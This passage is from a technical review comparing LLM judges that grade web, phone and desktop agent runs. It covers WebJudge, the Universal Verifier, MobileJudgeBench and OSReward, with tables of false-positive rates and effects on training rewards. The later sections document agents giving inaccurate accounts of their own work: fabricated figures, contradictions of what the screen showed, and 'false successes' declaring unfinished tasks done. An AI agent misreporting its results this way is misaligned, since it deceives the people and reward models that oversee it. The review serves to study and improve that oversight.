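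Suppose the judge instead receives the two highest-ranked screenshots for each requirement. The hotel page and one results page rank highest for both the date and dog requirements. For cancellation, the pop-up ranks first and an irrelevant screenshot ranks second. The judge therefore receives four images, including the pop-up, which is the only screenshot that proves the cancellation requirement was met.

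Ranking screenshots by requirement also makes the scoring model's task easier. The pop-up only has to score higher on cancellation than the other screenshots do. A single ranking would keep it only if the model scored new evidence for one requirement above a sixth view of two others, and the model can't make that comparison while scoring one screenshot at a time.

With a limit of fifty screenshots, WebJudge would keep the pop-up in this run if it scored at least 3 out of 5. It would drop the pop-up only if more than fifty screenshots scored higher, which would take a much longer run. In a run of 60, the judge is more likely to overlook the pop-up than never to be shown it, because it is one small panel among about twenty nearly identical results pages.

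### How the Universal Verifier selects its evidence

The Universal Verifier comes from Microsoft Research and Browserbase, a company that runs cloud browsers for AI agents. Rosset and colleagues designed it around a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a number of points. A model writes the rubric from the task alone. In early versions, the model wrote the rubric and scored the run in the same call, and it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.

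A model then scores every screenshot against every criterion, which gives a table with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. Each call fills one row, and the calls can run in parallel. Rosset and colleagues show such a table for the task of finding the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buying it on Amazon. The magazine pages score highest in the first column and the purchase pages in the last, so the high scores run diagonally down the table.

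For each criterion, the verifier keeps the *k* highest-scoring screenshots, with two rules that favour later ones. If screenshots tie, it keeps the later one, and once a criterion has a screenshot that scores above 7, it can ignore earlier ones that score below 5. The reasoning is that a later screenshot is more likely to show the current state, for instance after the agent has corrected a filter. A model then examines each selected screenshot and records what it shows about the criterion.

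For a run of 47 screenshots with three criteria and *k* set to 5, the Universal Verifier selected ten different screenshots and made 65 calls. WebJudge would need 49 calls for the same run.

A rubric written in advance can't list everything an agent might do wrong. In one run, the user wanted to compare the shipping costs of a car part on two sites, and the agent also added the part to the cart. A screenshot of the cart could easily score low on every criterion, since none concerns buying. The verifier therefore has a separate step that looks for lasting changes the user did not ask for.

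The verifier returns a process score, which is the share of rubric points the agent earned, and an outcome, which is a yes or no on whether the user would consider the task done. An agent that does everything correctly until a login page stops it can get a perfect process score and a failed outcome. The other judges in this section give only a verdict on success, so the figures below are for the outcome.

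### Scoring with and without screenshots

The verifier scores its rubric twice. In the first pass, the scoring model has only the text of what the agent did and claimed. In the second, it also has the evidence from the selected screenshots, which overrides the agent's claims wherever the two conflict.

Rosset and colleagues included the text-only pass, even though the second pass has the same text plus the screenshots, because a model that can see the screenshots may use them to justify a claim that the agent made without any basis. Scoring the text separately shows which points are supported only by the agent's own statements. The verifier looks more closely where the two scores differ.

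Some of the errors this process found are small. An agent read the summary of a paper on image captioning and reported a 6.2% improvement on a standard measure, when the page on its screen showed 2.8%. In the face-wash run, the agent wrote "Caron" for the brand "Cardon" and lost a point. Neither error is visible in the text alone, and a person checking quickly could miss both.

The verifier treats three kinds of mismatch as failures:

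- In a contradiction, the screenshots show the opposite of what the agent claims. The agent says that a business has no online booking, but a booking calendar was on the screen.
- In a fabrication, nothing supports the claim, such as a price that appears in no screenshot.
- In an omission, the agent never opened a page it needed. Asked for the top ice-hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference, it checked only one of the conference's two divisions.

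The verifier doesn't always count missing evidence against the agent. It accepts a correct result that the screenshots confirm, even if the agent never explained it. It also lets the agent conclude that a business has no online booking if no page of its website offers it. Checking that conclusion requires the contents of every page, but the final scoring model receives only a selection of the screenshots, so it depends on the earlier step to catch anything relevant in the others.

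The verifier counted 0.8 to 1.1 hallucinations per run for Fara-7B, Microsoft's small computer-use model, and 0.4 to 0.5 for GPT-5, depending on the benchmark. These counts come from the whole pipeline, so they don't show how many errors the verifier caught by comparing the two passes.

### CUAVerifierBench

To measure the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 runs by Fara-7B with human labels for process and outcome. Microsoft annotators labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, and outside annotators hired through Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, with at least two people per run. The table gives the outcome results for the verifier and two older judges, first with the models those judges normally use and then with GPT-5.2, the model the verifier uses. "FP" and "FN" are the false-positive and false-negative rates.

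| Judge and model | FP, in-house | FN, in-house | Kappa, in-house | FP, outside | FN, outside | Kappa, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebVoyager* judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| *WebVoyager* judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
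| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the fewest false positives on both sets. The paper's headline claim is a false-positive rate near zero, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for the *WebVoyager* judge. Those figures come from the in-house runs, with the older judges running on their older models. The verifier also rejects nearly a third of successful runs.

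The in-house runs were also the development set. Over three weeks, the lead designer checked 32 versions of the verifier against the labels on these runs, and kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7. The annotators had also followed the same principles that the verifier was built on. The false-positive rate of 1% on these runs is therefore likely to be lower than the rate on new ones, and the rate on the outside runs was 8%.

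The labels on the outside runs have a different problem. Annotators judged each run twice, first independently and then after reading the verifier's verdict and scores, and the table uses the second set of labels. Rosset and colleagues report the verifier's agreement with both sets in an appendix, and the counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing it |
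|---|---|---|
| Runs that people counted as successes, of 106 | 29 | 17 |
| Successes the verifier accepted | 11 | 11 |
| Successes the verifier rejected | 18 | 6 |
| Failures the verifier accepted | 4 | 4 |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that the independent labels marked as successful. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other also depends on the later labels. Two annotators who had not seen the verdict agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57, well above the verifier's 0.39.

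There is still a good case for the later labels. Annotators changed 34 individual outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure after the verifier had pointed out a problem. The verifier found a real mistake by one annotator, who had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the filters were right, then saw that a cheaper car was still visible in the results. But 33 of the 34 changes moved towards the verifier's verdict, and some annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation. A control group that read equally detailed arguments from another judge would help distinguish corrected mistakes from deference. Meanwhile, the older judges are at a disadvantage, because a run that annotators reclassified as a failure counts as a false positive for any judge that accepted it.

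Research groups also disagree about what counts as success. An expert on the Universal Verifier team reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successes and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one of the 8, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one whose picture was a screenshot of a phone.

### What a low false-positive rate means for training and scores

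Browserbase describes the verifier as the first one accurate enough to use as a reward in training, and writes that when it reports a success, the agent succeeded. This is nearly true on the in-house runs. On the outside runs, 4 of the 15 runs it accepted (27%) were failures, and the averages over three repetitions in the main table imply that more than a third were. Precision is lower on the outside runs because Fara-7B failed most of those tasks.

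WebJudge does much worse on the same runs. At its reported rates with o4-mini, it would accept about 15 successes and 36 failures, so roughly 70% of what it accepted would be wrong. The Universal Verifier is the better choice as a reward, but a developer would still have to allow for wrong rewards on tasks that the agent rarely completes. Rosset and colleagues did not train an agent with the verifier.

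The choice of judge also changes benchmark scores substantially. On Online-Mind2Web, an agent running on GPT-5 had a success rate of 62.0% under WebJudge and 48.6% under the Universal Verifier. On *WebVoyager*'s tasks, the same agent scored 90.6% under that benchmark's own judge and 71.0% under the verifier. Rosset and colleagues treat their verifier as the reference in this comparison, but its scores could be too low because it rejects many successful runs. The older judges' scores are probably too high.

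### The same model for every judge

Much of the verifier's advantage in false-positive rate comes from its model. When the *WebVoyager* judge switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, with the same prompt and screenshots, its false-positive rate on the in-house runs fell from 45% to 10%. But it also rejected far more successful runs, so its kappa rose only from 0.31 to 0.43. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's design, as well as its model, explains the difference between the two judges.

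They also ran the verifier on older models, which allows the reverse comparison. Balanced accuracy in this table is calculated from the error rates on the in-house runs.

| Model | Older judge | Its false positives | Its balanced accuracy | Verifier's false positives | Verifier's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *WebVoyager* judge | 45% | 65.5% | 36% | 76.0% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 72.5% | 15% | 80.0% |
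| GPT-5.2 | *WebVoyager* judge | 10% | 73.0% | 1% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 7% | 68.0% | 1% | 83.5% |

The design helps with every model, by 7.5 to 15.5 points. But the design alone doesn't bring the false-positive rate near zero, since the same pipeline running on GPT-4o accepted more than a third of the failures. On the outside runs, where the verifier and the *WebVoyager* judge can be compared only on GPT-5.2, the verifier's balanced accuracy was 80.5%, against 77% for the *WebVoyager* judge. With 17 successes in the data, judging one of them differently changes balanced accuracy by about three points, so the verifier's lead could be chance.

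One result casts doubt on the value of selecting screenshots. With GPT-5.2, the *WebVoyager* judge had a higher kappa than WebJudge on both sets, although it takes every screenshot, or the last 30 if there are more. On Online-Mind2Web in 2025, with o4-mini, WebJudge had been seven points ahead. A newer model may handle many images better and so need selection less. WebJudge may also have scored lower because it ignores the final answer, which on many tasks is what the user wanted. Another possible explanation is the setup. Rosset and colleagues give WebJudge's limit as five screenshots in one place and about 30 to 50 in another, and a limit of five would create a real risk of crowding out important screenshots.

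### How much the choice of screenshots contributes

Rosset and colleagues give two explanations for the verifier's lead and don't settle between them. In their main results they attribute it to the way the verifier scores screenshots, but in the appendix they attribute it to the rubric, the two scoring passes and the structured final check. They also estimate, from the history of their experiments, that better rubrics alone accounted for roughly half of the gain in kappa.

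The rubric examples make that estimate believable. One user asked for a live music event in Nashville and for songs by its performers. An early rubric gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. The improved rubric dropped those criteria, and the same run earned 5 of 6 points and passed. Choosing different screenshots could not have corrected the first verdict, because the criteria were wrong.

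A test with fixed rubrics supports the same conclusion. When o4-mini scored runs with rubrics it had written itself, it accepted nine of the 59 failed in-house runs (15%). With rubrics from GPT-5.2, it accepted four (7%) and rejected the same share of successes as before. GPT-4o's rate of wrong acceptances fell only slightly with the better rubrics, from 36% to 34%.

These tests vary the models that write and apply the rubric, but none keeps the rubric and scoring steps fixed and changes only which screenshots the verifier examines. A direct test would compare three ways of choosing the same number of screenshots: by criterion, by a single ranking, and at even intervals through the agent's run. Each would need several repetitions, because the verifier's kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across runs with identical prompts.

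## How many screenshots, and how sharp: MobileJudgeBench on phone tasks

WebJudge and the Universal Verifier both make dozens of model calls to choose the right screenshots. Taking screenshots at even intervals through the run requires far less compute, and on phone tasks it seems to work surprisingly well. The evidence comes from MobileJudgeBench, a benchmark for judges of Android runs that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026. Their own judge, which receives up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots, matched human verdicts on 90.9% of runs at best, slightly more than any of the five judges they adapted from earlier work. Those five did not include WebJudge or the Universal Verifier.

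### The runs and their labels

MobileJudgeBench has 931 runs on 289 tasks in 68 apps. The tasks come from six existing phone benchmarks. Four agents running on GPT-5-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, UI-TARS-72B and Llama 3.3 attempted them. About 38% of the runs have eight screenshots or fewer, and only 12 have more than 48.

Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four of them judging each run, and settled disagreements by discussion. They counted 492 runs as successes and 439 as failures. Because the split is so even, plain accuracy is easier to interpret here than on the web benchmarks, where most runs fail.

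Before the discussion, pairs of student annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs on average. The best judges match the final labels about as often, so a one-point difference between two of them may only reflect how the students resolved borderline cases. The students worked from the recorded screenshots, actions and agent reasoning, and did not inspect the phone's files or databases.

### Six ways to present a phone run

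The six judges differ mainly in what they receive from the run:

- The final-screen judge comes from *A3* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in popular Android apps. It receives the last screenshot and the accessibility tree of that screen. Unlike the last-screen judges for web agents, it gets no action log.
- The checklist judge also comes from *A3*. A model splits the task into conditions, such as "Gmail is opened" and "Draft folder is selected". The judge looks at a few consecutive screens at a time, ticks off the conditions it sees, and accepts the run if it has ticked them all.
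- The summary judge is an adaptation of the AgentRewardBench judge for web agents. It receives the last screenshot, a list of the elements on that screen and a step-by-step summary of the run.
- The text judge comes from AndroidArena, another phone benchmark. It reads the actions and the elements on each screen in order, and gets screenshots only if the run has no such text.
- The marked-screenshot judge comes from the benchmark SPA-Bench. It receives every screenshot, with a red dot wherever the agent tapped.
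- The baseline judge is the one that Wang and colleagues designed. It reads the list of actions and gets up to 48 screenshots at even intervals, always including the first and last, each shrunk until its longer side measures 600 pixels. It gets no accessibility trees and no agent reasoning.

MobileJudgeBench ran each judge on five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.6V, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the mean in the last column is calculated from the other columns.

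| Judge | Qwen | GPT-5-mini | Gemini | GLM | Claude | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final screen | 81.5 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| Checklist | 80.0 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Text | 84.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 84.7 |
| Marked screenshots | 80.1 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Summary | 84.9 | 82.8 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 87.2 | 86.1 |
| Baseline | 85.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 86.0 | 87.7 |

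The final-screen judge is the weakest on average. The summary judge, which sees the same screen plus a written history, scores 6.4 points higher. Replacing that history with up to 48 screenshots adds only another 1.6 points. On these tasks, a judge evidently needs some record of the earlier steps, but whether that record is text or screenshots matters less.

The prompts also differ, so the differences in evidence may not fully explain the gaps in the table. Under the baseline prompt, for example, a run still counts as a success if the agent completes the task partway through and keeps acting, unless its later actions undo the result. The summary judge has to answer three questions about the run in addition to whether it succeeded.

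The checklist judge does surprisingly poorly, given that it goes through the whole run. One plausible reason is that errors accumulate. If a task has four conditions and the judge recognises each one 90% of the time, it will accept only about 66% of successful runs, which is close to the 64% it accepted with GPT-5-mini. *A3* had reported roughly 93% agreement between its model judges and people, but those judges passed the agents on only 4% to 22% of tasks. A judge could agree with people most of the time on such runs by rejecting nearly all of them.

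Wang and colleagues also calculated that the judge's design accounts for 49% of the variation in accuracy and its model for 21%. When they leave out the two A3 judges, the shares become 11% and 49%, and they conclude that among competitive designs the model matters most. But one of those two, the final-screen judge, is the only one of the six with no history, so leaving it out also removes the largest difference in evidence. The calculation supports a narrower conclusion, that once a judge has some usable record of the whole run, switching to a better model helps more than rearranging the record.

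### What a judge gains from the history

Accuracy does not show which kinds of mistakes the final-screen judge makes. The table below gives approximate counts for the six judges on GPT-5-mini, calculated from their precision and recall.

| Judge, on GPT-5-mini | Successes accepted, of 492 | Failures accepted, of 439 |
|---|---|---|
| Final screen | 305 | 32 |
| Checklist | 314 | 26 |
| Summary | 370 | 38 |
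| Text | 436 | 54 |
| Baseline | 468 | 62 |
| Marked screenshots | 470 | 65 |

The baseline judge accepts about 163 more successful runs than the final-screen judge, but also 30 more failed runs. Its precision is slightly lower, at 88.3% against 90.5%. On a benchmark with a true success rate of 53%, the final-screen judge would report 36% and the baseline judge would report 57%.

With all five models, the baseline judge recognises more successes than the final-screen judge, by 10 to 33 percentage points. The effect on failed runs is much less consistent. With Gemini, the baseline judge accepts slightly fewer failures, while with GLM it accepts nearly twice as many (about 108 instead of 59). A longer record gives a judge more chances to find evidence of success, and some models seem to find it in failed runs too.

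*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) ran a cleaner test, giving a judge called ZeroGUI either the last two or the last ten screenshots of each run. The test covered 1,409 desktop, phone and web runs, and the results are averages over eight models.

| Screenshots | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 79.1% | 84.9% | 70.7% |
| Last 10 | 85.0% | 84.9% | 84.9% |

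Precision didn't change, while recall rose by 14 points. Four other judges in the same study, most of them designed around the final screen, also gained 9 to 17 points of recall when they received ten screenshots. Their precision changed by about a point at most. This matches the result in WebVoyager, where nearly all the benefit of earlier screenshots came from recognising successes.

The benefit was smaller on phones. For the four models with complete figures, eight more screenshots raised ZeroGUI's accuracy by 8 to 12 points on Ubuntu desktop tasks. On Android tasks, the same four models gained less than 3 points on average, and one of them lost a point. (For another model, the published results with two and ten screenshots are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error. If so, the true average gain is probably larger than the table suggests.)

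### More screenshots or sharper ones

*A3* describes an early attempt to show a judge a whole run by merging all its screenshots into one image. This worked for runs of fewer than six screens, but longer runs made the image so compressed that the judge was liable to get confused and hallucinate.

Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off by giving their baseline judge more and more screenshots at lower and lower resolutions, keeping the total cost about the same. The reduced screenshots had 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64 as many pixels as the originals.

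The standard setting confirms this reading. Their software builds on *AndroidWorld* (2024), which simulates a Pixel 6 phone. *Mirage-1* (2025), which tests an agent in that environment, gives the screenshot size as 2400 by 1080. The 600-pixel limit is a quarter of the longer side, so the resized image has a sixteenth of the pixels.

| Screenshots, at most | Size of each | Total pixels, in full-size screenshots | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, GPT-5-mini |
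|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2400 × 1080 | 3 | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 1200 × 540 | 4 | 86.5% | 91.2% |
| 48 | 600 × 270 | 3 | 85.6% | 90.6% |
| 192 | 300 × 135 | 3 | 82.3% | 86.6% |

Sixteen screenshots at a quarter of the pixels did best on both models, but this setting has a third more pixels in total than the others. Its lead over 48 screenshots is also small, about six runs on GPT-5-mini and eight on Qwen. The 48-screenshot setting scores 90.8% elsewhere in the study instead of 90.6%, so repeating the same judge can change the verdict on a couple of runs.

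The settings with the fewest and most screenshots are clearly worse than those in between. With three screenshots, the judge sees the start, middle and end of the run, but only two of these are useful because the starting screen shows nothing the agent did. With 192, each screenshot is only 135 pixels wide.

### Whether the number really matters most

The lengths of the runs make it hard to accept Wang and colleagues' conclusion from this experiment that screenshot count is "the dominant design variable". The 48-screenshot and 192-screenshot settings are upper limits, and all but 12 of the 931 runs contain 48 screenshots or fewer. In those 919 runs, both settings give the judge the same screens at different sizes.

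Take a run with 12 screenshots:

| Setting | Screenshots the judge receives | Total pixels, in full-size screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 at full size | 3 | 3 |
| 16 at 1/4 | 12 | 3 |
| 48 at 1/16 | 12 | 0.75 |
| 192 at 1/64 | 12 | 0.19 |

The settings don't have even roughly equal costs for this run. The judge gets all 12 screenshots in each of the last three settings, and only their resolution falls from one row of the table to the next. The drop in accuracy between the 48-screenshot and 192-screenshot settings, 3.3 points on Qwen and 4.0 on GPT-5-mini, is therefore almost entirely due to resolution.

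More screenshots improve accuracy when the judge starts with few, but the benefit soon levels off. Going from 3 to 16 raised accuracy by 2.7 points for Qwen and 4.1 for GPT-5-mini, even though each screenshot lost three quarters of its pixels. In a separate test of GPT-5-mini at the standard size, eight evenly spaced screenshots gave 89.6% accuracy, about one point less than 48 screenshots did. This was a fair test of number alone because 62% of the runs had more than eight screenshots, and in those runs the judge saw fewer of them.

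On short phone runs, eight to sixteen readable screenshots appear to be enough, and making them unreadable lowers accuracy about as much as cutting their number to three. The exact image sizes won't apply to desktops. Phones use many pixels for each letter, so a phone screenshot can lose 15 of every 16 pixels and remain mostly legible, but the same reduction could make the small text in a spreadsheet or file dialog unreadable.

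### Even intervals or eventful moments

Evenly spaced screenshots could miss a confirmation message that appears for only one step. To check this, Wang and colleagues built a sampler that gives priority to screenshots around informative actions, such as typing, switching apps, changing page or ending the run. They compared it with even spacing on GPT-5-mini, keeping everything else unchanged.

With 48 screenshots, the methods can differ only on the 12 longest runs. The judge was correct on 11 of these with event-based sampling and 10 with even sampling. The test with eight screenshots is more informative because screenshots had to be dropped from most runs. The judge was correct on 89.6% of runs with even sampling and 89.3% with event-based sampling. Its verdicts differed between the two methods on 57 runs, and it was correct on 30 of these with even sampling and 27 with event-based sampling,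 about what chance would produce.

Choosing screenshots could still help. The event-based sampler selects by action type without using the user's instruction, whereas WebJudge and the Universal Verifier score each screenshot against the task. The runs are also short enough that no method has much room to do better. A judge that receives eight of 16 screenshots gets about every second one, and most screens stay visible for more than one step. In a run of 200, eight evenly spaced screenshots would be about 28 steps apart, and a bad choice could easily miss the decisive one.

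### Trees and reasoning as extra text

The baseline judge can also receive the agent's reasoning and a list of the elements on each screen. Wang and colleagues tested both additions with three full-size screenshots. The judge had the action log in every case.

| Added to three screenshots | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Accessibility trees | 84.1% | 86.7% |
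| Agent's reasoning | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Both | 84.1% | 89.9% |

The extra text hardly changed Qwen's score. GPT-5-mini's score rose 1.7 points with the reasoning, fell 0.4 with the trees, and rose 2.8 (about 26 runs) with both. Perhaps the trees are more useful to a judge when the reasoning shows what the agent was trying to do, although the difference between reasoning alone (88.8%) and both (89.9%) is only about ten runs.

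With both kinds of text, three screenshots come within 1.3 points of the 16-screenshot setting, so text can partly make up for missing images. MobileJudgeBench concludes that the extra text is unnecessary once the judge has enough screenshots. This may be right, but the paper varies the text only at three screenshots. Its results don't show whether 16 screenshots with the agent's reasoning would beat 16 without it, or whether the reasoning also makes the judge accept more failed runs.

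### The runs that nearly every judge got wrong

To find out why judges fail, Wang and colleagues looked for runs that at least four of the five adapted judges got wrong, leaving out the baseline judge. They found 48 such runs when the judges used GPT-5-mini and 78 when they used Qwen, and sorted them by cause. Two people independently sorted a sample of 30 and agreed on 29.

| Cause | Error | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
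|---|---|---|---|
| Last-frame anchoring | successful run rejected | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar success state | successful run rejected | 9 | 4 |
| Invisible state change | successful run rejected | 7 | 1 |
| Verification gap | successful run rejected | 2 | 1 |
| Surface UI match | failed run accepted | 8 | 17 |
| Constraint violation | failed run accepted | 5 | 27 |
| Partial completion | failed run accepted | 5 | 27 |

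*Last-frame anchoring* means the judge relies too heavily on the final screenshot. In one run, the user asked for a subfolder called "Agent_created" in the phone's camera folder. The agent created it, then went to another screen. The judges rejected the run because the final screenshot didn't show the subfolder.

Telling the judge that success partway through a run counts may help just as much as showing it more screenshots, which the researchers suggest. Only the final-screen and summary judges were limited to the last screenshot. At least four of the five judges wrongly rejected each of these runs, so at least two of them had evidence from earlier in the run and didn't give it enough weight. The baseline prompt does say that success partway through counts. On GPT-5-mini, the baseline judge missed only about 24 successes in total, so it must have recognised some of the 30 that the other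 judges missed.

Desktop judges make the same mistake. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional work across several Windows programs, reports that its judge missed goals the agent had reached briefly and then hidden by minimising or switching windows. The judge also wrongly accepted steps that looked successful in the history when another window covered the actual result.

An *invisible state change* is harder to fix because no screenshot shows the result. One agent had to add several songs to a music player's queue. It chose "Add to queue" from a menu for each song but never opened the queue. The annotators labeled the run a success, but they had no picture of the queue either, so they must have inferred success from the menu taps. A strict judge that fails the run for lack of proof is wrong by this label, though its verdict is hard to fault. More or sharper screenshots of the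 same run can't show whether the songs were added, but a judge that can operate the phone could open the queue and check.

A *verification gap* is similar, except that there is proof for part of the task. A user wanted to add a link to a profile, change the gender setting and make the account private. Brief messages confirmed the link and the gender setting, but no screenshot showed the account switching to private.

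*Unfamiliar success states* are cases where the judges and the benchmark define success differently. Given the instruction "Start chatting in message", the agent opened a new conversation and stopped. The judges required a sent message, but the benchmark counts opening the conversation as success.

### Accepting a screen that looks right

MobileJudgeBench calls it a *surface UI match* when a judge accepts a run because the screen merely resembles the expected result. One user asked for the cheapest one-way flight from Hong Kong to London on 31 August. The agent reached a page with the right cities and date but never identified the cheapest flight, yet all five judges accepted the run.

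In the *constraint violation* example, the agent was asked for the nearest car park. It opened one of the results in Google Maps, and none of the judges checked whether it was the closest. In one *partial completion* example, the agent typed the right file name and text into a note but never saved it. The judges saw both in the editor and accepted the run. A script like those in *AndroidWorld* could detect that the file did not exist by checking the phone's storage.

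The two models mostly erred in opposite directions. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 runs were successes that the judges rejected, while with Qwen, 71 of the 78 were failures that they accepted. Only 22 runs appear in both groups. What the judges were shown can't explain the difference, because each judge received the same input on both models. The marked-screenshot judge, for example, always gets every screenshot, yet it accepted about 176 of the 439 failed runs on Qwen and only 65 on GPT-5-mini.

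This affects what a designer should change. With GPT-5-mini, many errors concern successes that are visible only in the middle of a run or not at all, so a better view of those moments might help. Qwen more often overlooked a requirement or accepted half of the task as enough, and more screenshots would not necessarily make it check a requirement such as the distance to the car park.

### Effects on rankings and training

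Wrong verdicts also distort comparisons between agents. Wang and colleagues ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by success rate, once using the human labels and once using each judge's verdicts. On GPT-5-mini, the final-screen judge's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human ranking, where 1 means identical rankings, and its success rates were off by 14 points on average. The baseline judge had a correlation of 0.96 and an average error of 5 points. Across all 30 pairings of judge and model, balanced accuracy was a good predictor of how closely the ranking matched the human one, but precision did not predict this at all.

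MobileJudgeBench also used the baseline judge as a reward in reinforcement learning, training a small agent, UI-TARS-7B, four times on easy AndroidWorld tasks. One run used the benchmark's own scripts as the reward, and the other three used the judge, each with a different model behind it. The scripts then scored all four trained agents.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy against human labels | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all 116 tasks |
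|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| Judge on GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| Judge on GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Judge on Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Less accurate rewards produced weaker agents. The agent trained on the scripts' reward had a built-in advantage, since the scripts also produced the final score. The other three rewards came from different models using the same judge setup and screenshot settings, so the experiment compares judge models and doesn't test whether showing the judge better evidence leads to a better agent. The reported computing time suggests only one training run per reward. If so, some of the smaller differences could be luck.

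GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate judges, but 93.7% of the runs GPT-5.2 accepted were real successes, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 as the judge had slightly better peak performance, which would make sense if rewarding failures does more harm than missing successes. But at the end of training, both agents completed 25.9% of the full set of tasks, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive.

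## The agent's own account as evidence: OSReward and related tests

Many judges read everything the agent wrote during a run, from its reasoning to its closing message. This text is easy to include and easy for a language model to follow, but it was written by the agent being judged. A judge may therefore grade the agent's account of the run even when the screen shows something else.

In the spreadsheet task, for example, an agent that misreads "Downloads" in the save dialog may write "The folder is set to Documents, so I can save now." If a judge gets only later screenshots, the agent's statement is its only evidence of which folder was selected.

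Leaving the text out can also deprive the judge of useful evidence. If the agent had read the dialog correctly, the same sentence would have accurately described a screen that the judge may never be shown.

### The runs and judges in OSReward

The largest test of this problem is OSReward, which Sun and colleagues published in July 2026. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions for live websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, and about 800 passed a check by other annotators. Agents running on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted these in runs of up to 100 steps.

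Three people independently labelled each of 1,128 runs after reading every screenshot, thought and action, and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the other 282. They also removed 109 runs with quality problems, which left 1,019 runs, with 440 successes and 579 failures. As in MobileJudgeBench, the annotators worked only from the recorded run.

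All 27 judge models received the same input: the instruction, the agent's thoughts and actions for every step, and the last five screenshots, with a red circle marking where the agent clicked. The prompt included a warning that the history might contain false claims of success and that listed actions might not have worked.

### False successes

A false success is a run in which the agent declares the task done but has failed. Judges often accepted such runs despite the warning in the prompt. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all judges and about two to one for the strongest models. Accepting an unfinished task accounted for two thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors.

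Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 89.7%. Sun and colleagues also selected a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed about. It contained 86 successes and 198 failures. Claude Opus 4.8 again did best, with 69.7% accuracy, while the average judge scored 52%. Rejecting every run would have matched Claude's accuracy, but its balanced accuracy would have been only 50%, compared with 69.7% for Claude.

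The hard runs are part of the full set, so the published percentages also give each judge's approximate results on the other 735 runs.

| Judge | Accuracy, hard set | Accuracy, other runs | Failures accepted, hard set (of 198) | Failures accepted, other runs (of 381) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 97% | 60 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3% | 98% | 64 | 7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.3% | 98% | 106 | 9 |
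| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 97% | 164 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 92% | 45 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 90% | 193 | 68 |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.8 score almost the same on the other runs but differ by 30 points on the hard ones. Most of these judges are reliable on ordinary failures but do poorly on the same group of about 200 runs. The low scores on the hard set are partly due to how it was selected, since its failed runs have records that read like those of completed tasks, so 52% accuracy is not a fair estimate for an ordinary sample. Still, even the best judge accepted 60 failures in the hard set, as many as the successes it accepted. GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failures but rejected 60 of the 86 successes.

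In some published cases, the evidence was visible on the screen. One task required the agent to run the command "git status", which lists the changed files in a software project. The command never appeared in the terminal, yet several judges accepted the agent's claim. In another case, the agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, but the result was zero even though the source figures on the screen were nonzero.

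On the hard set, judges were also better at catching bad plans than misread screens or misplaced clicks. This makes sense if they rely heavily on the text. A bad plan is visible in the agent's reasoning, but an agent that misreads the screen also describes it incorrectly, so its account looks consistent.

Asking several judges doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by only about a point. At least one judge was right on 99% of the runs, but voting doesn't identify which one.

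### Removing one kind of input at a time

Sun and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time to see how it affected the judges' verdicts. The tests that removed an input used twelve of the judges. The table compares each change with the standard input of five screenshots and the full text.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots | less than half a point | 5–7% |
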